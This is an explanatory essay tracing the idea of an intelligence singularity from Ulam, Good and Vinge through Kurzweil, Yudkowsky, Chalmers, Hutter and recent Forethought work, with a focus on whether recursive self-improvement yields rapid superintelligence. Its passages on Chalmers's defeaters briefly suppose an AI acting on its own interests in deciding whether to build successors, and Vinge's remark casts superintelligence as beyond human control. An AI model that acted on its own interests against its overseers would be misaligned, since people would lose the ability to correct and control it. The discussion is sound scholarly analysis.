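# The intelligence singularity: the claim that an intelligence explosion follows soon after AI passes human intelligence

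## What did "the singularity" mean before it was narrowed to intelligence?

The technological singularity is the idea that technological change will at some point become so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot go on as before. Since the 1950s, writers have used the phrase to mean a general acceleration of technology, a future that nobody can foresee, a merger of people with their machines, or a machine that designs better machines. The intelligence singularity is the narrower claim that once AI passes human intelligence, it soon produces far greater intelligence by designing its own successors. This claim shares a name with the broad idea, but most of the argument for it comes from a 1965 paper whose author used the word "explosion" instead.

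### Some terms

*Human-level AI* does intellectual work about as well as people do. If a firm could hand an accountant's whole job to a program, including awkward clients and odd cases, without a drop in quality, it would have human-level AI for accounting. The term usually covers most intellectual work rather than one profession, and authors disagree about what qualifies.

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, including physics, law, programming and military strategy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else.

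*Recursive self-improvement* means AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI. For example, a model might find a way to train its successor with half the computing power. The developers could then use the computing power saved to make the successor more capable, and it would find the next efficiency gain sooner than its predecessor would have.

An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's own work on AI. A laboratory that once needed a year for each new generation of AI might need three months for the next, then a few weeks. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee this. If each round of self-improvement yields half the gain of the previous one, the total gain never exceeds twice that of the first round, and progress eventually stalls.

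AI can also contribute to the feedback loop at different points. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates AI's contributions to software, chip technology and chip production. Software has the shortest delay, because each round takes about as long as training a new model. Chip production has the longest, because new factories have to be built.

### Von Neumann's conversation and Good's machine

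The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who created game theory and did early work on electronic computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

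That sentence is weak evidence for anyone's theory. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, did not put the words in quotation marks, and did not say who chose them. The surrounding passage is more informative. Just before that sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might lose their curiosity about science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind". The passage is about the human way of life and does not mention thinking machines.

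In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Elsewhere in the memoir, Ulam compares von Neumann's way of forecasting politics from history to "analytic continuation", a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That technique fails at a singularity. Ulam and von Neumann may therefore have used the word to mean a point where extrapolation from the past fails, without suggesting that anything would become infinite, but this is a guess.

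In a separate line of thought, Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing, thought it probable in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had started to think. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the remark in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, in a timeline of early ideas, and traces the next step to a 1959 text by the statistician I. J. Good.

Good (1965) gave the full version six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything again.

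This argument takes up only a few lines of Good's paper. He opened by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, then spent most of some fifty pages on how a brain might represent and recall meaning, because he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what later machines would be like, since ultraintelligent machines would design them on principles of their own. He thus already raised, in passing, the idea that the future past this point can't be foreseen. He also started from a machine far more intelligent than any human, whereas later writers start from one that has only just matched or passed human intelligence.

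### Vinge's black hole

Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, connected the word "singularity" with machine intelligence in an opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In a passage that Slashdot reproduces, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

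Vinge's comparison with a black hole takes the word "singularity" from mathematics into physics. In the standard theory, density becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole and the equations stop giving answers. The event horizon surrounds the centre, and light cannot cross it outwards, so nobody outside can see in. Vinge used the image to describe a future that people cannot see into. The arrival of one greater mind would be enough to block the view, even if technology did not grow without limit or accelerate.

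Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence, and AI was only one of them. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The last two routes don't require a machine that thinks for itself, so a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without one. He thought amplifying human intelligence would very likely be much easier than building pure AI, and suggested simple first steps, such as letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments.

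Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals solve problems at roughly the pace of natural selection. Humans solve many of the same problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Minds that ran such experiments at much higher speed would be to us as we are to animals, and they could create more intelligent minds in less time. But Vinge thought superhuman intelligence involved more than speed. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years.

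Vinge also distinguished his view from those of von Neumann and Good. He thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind, which would end in a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought Good had recognized the runaway process but missed its most disturbing consequence. Good had made his claim about the last invention conditional on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge replied that such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

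Vinge's essay does not define the singularity consistently. It first says that the essence of the singularity is superhumanity, and later that it is the "intellectual runaway". The first could happen without the second, since a superhuman mind might try to build a better one and fail. Elsewhere in the essay, the singularity is the point where "our models must be discarded", which concerns our knowledge rather than the machines. Vinge gave this last reason for the name two years later in a *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

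### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from minds to technology as a whole. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book, Kurzweil (2005) describes the Singularity as a period, rather than an instant, when technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies better tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially. He illustrates this with a lake whose lily pads double in number every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than 1 percent of the water, and seven doublings later they have covered the whole lake and killed the fish.

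As evidence, Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web and found that the gaps between them shrink steadily towards the present. He did the same with fifteen lists by different compilers to show that the pattern did not depend on his own choice of events. The lists do show that, but all the compilers may share a bias towards the recent past, which people know in more detail than the remote past. That bias alone would crowd the milestones towards the present.

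A plain exponential curve has no special point at which to place a singularity. Kurzweil places it beyond the "knee of the curve", where growth looks almost vertical, but the apparent knee moves whenever the scale of the axes changes. His answer, in effect, is that the break exists for an onlooker. He says that growth rates will remain finite, but that history will appear to rupture from the viewpoint of biological humans who have not enhanced themselves.

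Kurzweil expected most people to take part in the Singularity, which he describes as the culmination of a merger between human thought and technology, after which no distinction remains between human and machine. In a set of questions and answers on his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he says that machine intelligence will match human intelligence and then far exceed it, while tiny robots in the body and brain join the two in "an intimate merger". He considers these future machines human, even though they will not be biological.

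The book also includes Good's loop. Kurzweil prints the 1965 passage as an epigraph, without the condition about docility, and predicts that machines will redesign themselves in a faster and faster cycle. Those who took their lead from Good expected the loop to break the old trend, but Kurzweil expects it to continue the trend, because machines that design machines can keep the acceleration going when unaided human researchers would be too slow.

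### Three schools and nine meanings

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that people were mashing distinct ideas into "Singularity paste". He separated three schools of thought and stated a core claim and a strong claim for each.

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. | Change follows smooth curves, which let us predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
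| Event horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will soon improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind. | To know what a smarter mind would do, one would have to be as smart. The future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Minds smarter than ours can use their intelligence to make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges far past ours before it meets physical limits. |

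The core claims are compatible. A person can believe that technology is accelerating, that it will one day improve on the human brain, that life will then become very strange, and that the improved minds will go on to improve themselves. But the strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The event-horizon school must object that this forecaster is trying to predict what a mind greater than any human's will do. The explosion school must object that progress will not follow that curve, because researchers who think at the speed of transistors will not keep to a pace set by human neurons.

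The horizon and explosion views conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell this out. If the future past a certain point is absolutely unpredictable, nobody is entitled to predict that intelligence will surge there. The horizon school seems to have overstated how unpredictable that future is. Its stock example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The school is right that one would have to play as well as Deep Blue to know where it would move, but a much weaker player could still have predicted that it would beat an amateur. We can therefore know something about where a greater mind will end up without knowing each step it will take.

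Yudkowsky treats the event horizon as the original meaning of "singularity" because Vinge, who coined the term in its technological sense, used it that way. Ulam complicates this a little, since he had used the word 25 years earlier in a remark about acceleration.

Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, cast the net wider. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings and agrees that three groups dominate, much the same three as Yudkowsky's. The other six are:

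- technology of any kind that speeds up the development of better technology
- the bare emergence of superintelligence
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism
- a crisis that growing complexity and interconnection bring on
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow
- progress that becomes infinite in a finite time

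Few people, if any, believe the last of these. Yet the name suggests it, and Sandberg says this has led some to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. People can also cite the same scholar for rival meanings. Kurzweil used the physicist Theodore Modis's clusters of historical milestones to show acceleration, but Sandberg lists Modis among the proponents of the S-shaped curve.

Sandberg lists the emergence of superintelligence separately from the intelligence explosion, and a small model in his paper justifies the distinction. In the model, human intelligence stays fixed at X, while machine intelligence rises in a straight line, Y = a + bt, where t is time, and eventually passes X. If people notice differences near their own level far more readily than differences well below it, machines will seem stuck for decades and then seem to leap past them, even though the machines' progress never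 sped up and no machine did any research on machines. Superintelligence can therefore arrive without an explosion, though to observers it could look very much like one.

He adds that singularities can also differ in extent and speed. The change may stay within one system or a small group, or it may spread through the whole economy. It may also happen on any timescale from that of computers to that of history, and none of the nine meanings determines which.

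Even the explosion school considered enhanced humans as well as AI. Yudkowsky illustrates its core claim with people whose brain-computer interfaces make them smart enough to design better interfaces. LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the later debate, mentions genetically altered humans as another possible starting point. The intelligence singularity keeps Good's loop but restricts it to AI.

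## What exactly does the intelligence singularity claim?

The claim of an intelligence singularity has four parts: AI passes human intelligence; that AI designs better AI, which designs better AI in turn; the resulting AI is far more intelligent than humans; and this happens soon after AI passes human intelligence.

People can accept some parts and reject others. For example, someone might expect AI to pass human intelligence, improve itself for a few rounds and then stall. That person accepts the threshold and the loop but not the size. Someone who expects superintelligence two centuries after human-level AI rejects only the time. The broader idea of a technological singularity doesn't require all four parts, and it adds a claim about human life.

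| | Technological singularity | Intelligence singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Some versions have none. Vinge's requires greater-than-human intelligence, but enhanced people would do. | AI passes human intelligence. |
| Loop | Technology of any kind helps to build better technology. | AI designs better AI. |
| Size | Technology advances enough to transform the world. | AI far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. |
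| Time | An instant, a decade or a longer period, depending on the author. | Soon after AI passes human intelligence. |
| Human life | It changes beyond recognition, and perhaps beyond prediction. | The claim covers only what AI can do. |

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the Singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that begins when AI becomes comprehensively more intelligent than humans, lasts perhaps a decade at most, and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. This definition of the broad idea comes close to the narrow claim because it includes a threshold and a time limit, but it doesn't require a loop in which AI builds better AI. A single superhuman AI that never built a successor could bring about such a Singularity.

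The threshold of human intelligence is also imprecise. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) define general AI as AI that outperforms at least 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But the loop only requires skill at AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. If so, AI could start the loop while it is still worse than people at running a hospital or negotiating a treaty.

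### Rosenbloom's definition

*Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) states the claim with unusual precision. ("Explorting" blends "exploring" and "exploiting".) Paul Rosenbloom, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, gives more than a hundred numbered definitions, starting with "object" and reaching the intelligence singularity at number 97.

He treats intelligence as an ideal that real minds only approximate. At the lowest level, an ideally rational agent chooses the best action given what it senses, remembers and wants. The next level adds learning over a lifetime, and the highest adds many other human abilities, such as using language, understanding oneself and working with others. AI has human-level intelligence if it approximates any of these levels about as well as humans do, and superhuman intelligence if it approximates any of them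 better than humans do.

Rosenbloom then counts how far a being stands from nature. A human has degree 0. A machine that people build has degree 1, and a machine that this machine builds has degree 2. A machine that modifies its own architecture also moves up a degree. The intelligence singularity occurs when three conditions hold:

1. An artificial being reaches superhuman intelligence.
2. It creates a successor, which creates another, and each approximates intelligence better than its maker did.
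3. The percentage by which each improves on the last never shrinks.

The third condition makes the growth exponential. If every generation is 10 percent better than the one before, the total improvement is more than tenfold after 25 generations and more than a hundredfold after 50.

This condition is stricter than the narrow claim needs. Suppose each system builds a more capable successor, but the improvement halves each time, from 100 percent to 50 percent to 25 percent and so on. Rosenbloom's definition excludes this sequence because the percentages shrink. Yet the final system would still be almost five times as capable as the first, which might be enough to count as far above us.

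Today's AI fits the second condition awkwardly, because people and AI systems build new AI together. Rosenbloom allows for beings of mixed degree but does not say whether they could satisfy the definition. In 2023 he saw no reason to think that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were a major step towards the intelligence singularity. He thought they exceeded people only in breadth, so they seemed poor candidates for building better agents. That judgement looks weaker now. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 AI systems wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them, although people still supervised much of the research.

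### How soon is "soon"?

Rosenbloom's definition is stated in generations and has no time limit. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, a tenfold improvement takes about 25 generations. That is half a year if each generation takes a week, and 25 centuries if each takes a century. Both cases satisfy all three conditions, so "soon" is a further claim that needs its own argument. Good's 1965 passage also gives no time limit, because he wrote only that an explosion would "then" follow.

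How fast a feedback loop grows depends on how long each cycle takes, as well as on how much each cycle adds. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. In Fermi's reactor, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. A small share of these emerged late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products, and without them the reaction would have died out. The neutron count therefore doubled only every two minutes, slowly enough for people to control it. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give the same figure of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster, with the same growth per generation.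 Yudkowsky adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but the arithmetic holds for any loop.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. This timescale describes the pace of progress, not the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence. Suppose that, at the present pace, it would take fifty years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A tenfold acceleration would compress three years of advances into less than four months, which meets the definition, but superintelligence would still take five years to arrive.

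Recursive self-improvement and a fast takeoff can also each occur without the other. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to AI safety, notes that a "hard takeoff", a sudden, quick transition to superintelligence, doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because human researchers might improve AI in large enough leaps on their own. Recursive self-improvement might also be gradual, at least at first.

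### Is there enough room above us?

Rosenbloom himself doubts the claim about size. He finds it "not at all clear" that there is enough headroom above human level for exponential improvement, or at least for more than a few generations of it. The worry is natural because he defines intelligence relative to an ideal, which nothing can exceed. If humans score half of what an ideal mind would, gains of 10 percent per generation, starting from human level, would run out before the eighth generation. If humans score only 1 percent, the same gains could continue for 48 generations.

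A formal theory of intelligence raises the same problem. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist at the Australian National University, uses a measure that scores every agent between zero and one. The score is the agent's expected performance across all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. The top score belongs to AIXI, an idealized agent that no computer could run. Hutter illustrates the ceiling with games. In noughts and crosses, thinking faster can't make a player who already knows the best strategy more intelligent at the game. Chess has a best strategy too, but finding it would take so much computation that players can only get closer to it.

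Whether growth in intelligence looks like an explosion can depend on the scale used to measure it. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score rises steadily towards the maximum of 1. If we replace each score I with 1/(1 − I), which ranks all players in the same order, the program's score grows without limit. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) objects more generally that exponential growth in intelligence depends entirely on how one measures it. Rosenbloom's third condition is open to this objection, because the size of a percentage improvement depends on the scale.

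Still, there are reasons to expect plenty of room above human intelligence. Hutter knows of no good argument that humans are near the top of even the biological scale. He doubts that we already achieve our goals about as well as possible, though he can't rule it out. He adds that even a tiny lead near the limit might decide who wins a contest. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that evolution shaped our brains for survival, and that we do science only by repurposing abilities that evolved for something else. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". These arguments make it unlikely that human intelligence is just below the limit, but we can't tell from them how far above us the limit is.

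### What other authors call it

The phrase "intelligence singularity" is rare, and Rosenbloom and Hutter use it differently. Hutter means infinite intelligence in a finite time, which he thinks the laws of physics probably forbid. Rosenbloom's meaning is much closer to what Hutter calls an "intelligence explosion", rapidly increasing intelligence far beyond human level.

Most authors who make the narrow claim call it an intelligence explosion, and some use "singularity" as a synonym. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, uses both terms for the same rapid rise to superintelligence. *Intelligence explosion*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, gives "technological singularity" as another name for the same event. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* also uses the broader term, "singularity", for the narrow claim.

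Other authors now keep the terms apart. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reserves "singularity" for its mathematical sense. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes that futurists have used the word for various pivotal moments, often with "an almost mystical undertone". According to AISafety.info, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the word much.

### Growth without smarter minds

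Yudkowsky says that an intelligence explosion is "not the same thesis" as a general speed-up of the economy or of technology, which people often call a singularity. His example of such a speed-up comes from a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson about emulations, which are computer simulations of scanned human brains. In Hanson's model, anyone who owns a computer can turn it into a skilled worker by running an emulation on it. The economy can then add workers as fast as it can build computers, and its output doubles within months.

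That would be an enormous change. Hanson estimates, as Hutter reports, that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. But Hanson's model contains no mind smarter than the smartest living person. It doesn't cover whether such a mind could exist or design a smarter one. The emulations reach human level, and their growing output pays for more computers, but those computers only run more workers of the same quality.

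In this case, technology advances fast without an intelligence explosion. It meets most definitions of the technological singularity, since human affairs could hardly continue as before if the economy doubled several times a year, but it doesn't meet the narrow claim's requirement on size. A sudden jump in economic growth after human-level AI would therefore not by itself show that AI was making itself smarter, because cheap copies of ordinary minds could also cause one.

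### Faster minds and smarter minds

Hutter makes a related distinction between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion. The usual argument for a speed explosion starts from the fact that computing speed doubled about every two years for a long time. If AI takes over the research behind that doubling, its speed doubles after two years, so it can do the next two years' worth of work in one year, the following two years' worth in six months, and so on. The intervals never add up to more than four years, however many doublings there are. The argument doesn't require the AI to have better ideas than its human predecessors.

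Hutter imagines minds living in a simulated world. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the minds make the same decisions as before and notice nothing, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the computer speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think about each thing they observe, so their decisions should improve. But they also wait longer, by their own clocks, for anything new to observe, so there may be a limit to how much the extra thinking helps. If the owners use the extra computing power to add more minds, no individual mind becomes faster or smarter. The population as a whole might become more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant, but Hutter doesn't think this is certain.

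He concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. A mind that thinks longer before each move often plays better, so extra speed can look like extra intelligence. But he thinks humans are clearly more intelligent than dogs, not merely faster, which was Vinge's point about the dog's mind running at high speed.

Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. Ord observes that recent models of recursive self-improvement often track how much computing power an AI needs to do a human researcher's job. When that requirement halves, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then look for ways to reduce it further. Ord calls this an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion". He regards it as a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do so where that worked better. But he thinks nobody has yet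 properly modelled the intelligence explosion itself.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the total amount of thinking rather than the quality of each thinker. They imagine starting with the equivalent of 100,000 expert human researchers. If that number kept doubling, it would pass the world's roughly ten million human researchers after seven doublings and the whole human population after seventeen. Such a workforce would satisfy the size part of the claim if size means collective ability, but not necessarily if it means minds that grasp things no human could.

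### Three explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three processes that people tend to lump together as the "singularity". In the *intelligence explosion*, AI's research ability grows far beyond that of all humans. In the *technology explosion*, society's rate of technological progress rises steeply and stays high, perhaps producing a century of progress in a decade. In the *industrial explosion*, the physical economy of factories, power plants and robots expands rapidly and keeps doing so.

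Each can lead to the next. Abundant AI researchers would invent things faster, including better robots. AI-controlled robots could then do the manual work in mines and factories, so that factories could build more factories without waiting for human workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that industrial output could double every few years or even months. They note that fruit flies, which have brains, digestion and working limbs, can double their total mass in less than a week, which suggests that much faster growth is physically possible. The expanded industry would also make more chips and electricity, which would give AI more computing power and start the cycle again.

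Ten times as much research produces less than ten times as much progress, so the links in this chain are weaker than their names suggest. Researchers find the easy ideas first, and many people working at once duplicate each other's efforts. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. Human research effort now grows by about 4 percent a year, or roughly 1.5-fold in a decade.

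Even their conservative scenario easily meets this threshold. In it, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human effort. That is about ten-millionfold growth in ten years, which in their model produces more than three centuries' worth of progress. Much of this result depends on assuming that computing power and efficiency keep improving for another decade, at somewhat below recent rates. But the scenario also assumes that AI's work on AI software does not set off a feedback loop, so it is a second example of very fast technological progress without the intelligence singularity. Unlike Hanson's example, it doesn't depend on scanning brains.

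### Smarter minds without faster technology

Conversely, an intelligence explosion could leave technology moving at much the same pace. Chan and colleagues write that even AI that exceeds humans in every area might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialized materials and comply with regulations. A superintelligence might design a promising drug in an afternoon, but testing it could still require following patients for five years.

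Hutter describes a more extreme version, an "inward explosion" in which a fixed amount of matter becomes an ever more efficient computer and the minds inside it think faster and faster. People outside could follow events for a while, then only in slow-motion recordings, and finally not at all. From a safe distance, the computer might look like an unusual physical object. Hutter contrasts this with an outward explosion, in which computers spread through more and more matter and compete with people for it. In an inward explosion, human technology and most of human life could carry on around the machine.

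MacAskill and Moorhouse think a technology explosion would probably follow anyway. Overall progress can be fast even if some fields make no progress, and mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology need few slow experiments. Where experiments limit progress, AI could do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best ones and analyse their results. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required growth in research effort to 10,000-fold, which is still only a thousandth of the growth in their conservative scenario.

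That margin resolves the worry about experiments only if more thinking can substitute for more experiments. In some fields it probably can't, at least at first. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that drug trials in humans are hard to speed up, and that people and institutions keep to their own schedules. In the United States, a key meeting on authorizing the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, a legal requirement that greater intelligence wouldn't shorten. If technology advanced at its usual pace in the years after human-level AI, that would be evidence against a technology explosion, but AI might still have become far more intelligent than us during those years.

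## Why would passing human intelligence set off an explosion?

Good's argument, written out in steps, is:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better machines still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence ends up far above ours.

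Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to deny, and step 3 follows from them. The conclusion depends on step 4, which doesn't follow from the first three. Step 3 compares the machine with human designers, but step 4 requires each machine to design something better than itself. Chalmers fills this gap. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine humans can design. So if it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself.

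One doubt is that a better designer doesn't always produce a better design, since an engineer who works twice as fast as her colleagues still has to build with the same steel. Another is that Good compared his machine with individuals ("any man however clever"), but thousands of people will build it together, drawing on decades of other people's work. A machine could outperform each of them individually without matching what they do as a group.

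Step 5 also requires the improvements to add up to a large total. Ord notes that even the repetition is only implicit in Good's passage. Good gave no reason why the tenth machine should improve on the ninth by as much as the second improved on the first.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In 2010 Chalmers turned the argument into one with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

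1. There will be AI (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+ (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++ (the amplification premise).

One of his reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people who can plan ahead should be able to do it much faster.

The extension premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers asks whether the method is "extendible", meaning easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve the method to produce geniuses. Copying a brain into a computer has the same drawback, because a more accurate copy would be no more intelligent than the original brain. Machine learning looks extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm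 or train the system for longer.

The amplification premise depends on what Chalmers calls a *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if one system is 5 percent more intelligent than another, the best system it can design is at least 5 percent more intelligent than the best the other can design. The percentage gain therefore doesn't shrink from one generation to the next. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. If gains of 5 percent continued for a hundred generations and then stopped, the last system would be about 130 times as intelligent as the first, on whatever scale of intelligence made the thesis true.

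The evidence Chalmers gives for this thesis is thin. He observes that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person is small on any broad scale, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that a small difference can matter a great deal for one invention, but not that the next small difference will matter as much. Yudkowsky looks to human evolution instead. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains did not become drastically harder to improve as they got better. He calls this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it concerns natural selection, which doesn't get better at producing brains as the brains improve.

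Yudkowsky also describes the opposite case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If improving an AI is such a problem, reinvesting the gains yields less and less, and progress soon levels off. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) similarly argues that an explosion requires scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Chalmers himself thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument. Only measurements of how fast research gets harder can settle whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle.

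All three premises include the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops an intelligent system from using an ability it has, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Lacking the ability itself doesn't count, because if it did, the argument could never fail. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters concern motivation. Governments might forbid the research, or an AI+ might realize that a more intelligent successor would not serve its interests. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then get there first. Ord lists restrictions that would count as defeaters, including a limit on how much AI may improve in a month and compulsory pauses at set levels of capability.

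If the premises hold and no defeater intervenes, superintelligence follows. But the core of the argument, like Rosenbloom's definition, describes progress in generations of AI systems, not years. Chalmers acknowledges that his reasoning from AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) to AI++ (superintelligence) omits the words "soon after". To justify including them, he adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than human brains.

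### Why the steps might be quick

The argument for a rapid explosion is based on what people can do with software but not with a brain, because one more human-level mind seems unlikely to start an explosion in a world that already has some eight billion. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* surveys these advantages of software.

The simplest reason is that AI can be copied. Each human researcher takes about 25 years to raise and educate. Once one program can do the job, each copy running on another computer adds a trained researcher. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single one of these companies already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if expert-level AI takes about as much computation to run as today's systems.

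Software can also run faster than a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 75 metres per second or less, while signals in a computer's wiring travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Unlike a brain, a program can be moved to better hardware. Sotala adds that digital minds could transfer skills directly and communicate better than people do. If one copy took a month to master a technique, the others could acquire it without repeating that month of work.

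These advantages would cause a large jump in progress when AI first reached the level of a good researcher, but they wouldn't all keep progress accelerating. With a fixed number of chips, a developer can run more copies or faster ones, but not both. A million copies of one mind would also share its blind spots. For progress to keep accelerating, the researchers themselves have to get better or cheaper to run, which is why an AI's ability to edit its own mind matters most. The edits Sotala lists include better algorithms, new mental modules and changes to a mind's motives. Yudkowsky argues that humans gained enormously from farming, science and computers but could never use those gains to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve its own mind.

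### Can AI improve the way it learns?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, gave six arguments against an intelligence explosion in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. In 2016 he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he thought people might have to "painfully" program much of it themselves.

Walsh challenges Chalmers's extension premise by distinguishing being good at a task from being good at getting better at it. He considers this one of his strongest arguments. He questions why developers, or the AI itself, should soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. People find it much easier to learn a skill than to learn how to learn. Average IQ test scores have risen for a century, but slowly. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, had transformed speech recognition by 2016, but the better speech recognition systems did not improve deep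 learning.

The last example fairly described the AI of the time, since a speech recognizer can't write a training program, however good it gets. But AI systems that work on algorithms can help improve how AI learns, and some already have. Ord gives cases in which AI has found better optimization methods for training neural networks, discovered a more efficient way to multiply matrices (the operation on which neural networks spend most of their time), and run experiments to improve other AI systems step by step. Walsh's distinction still matters, because none of these cases shows AI replacing the basic method with a much better one.

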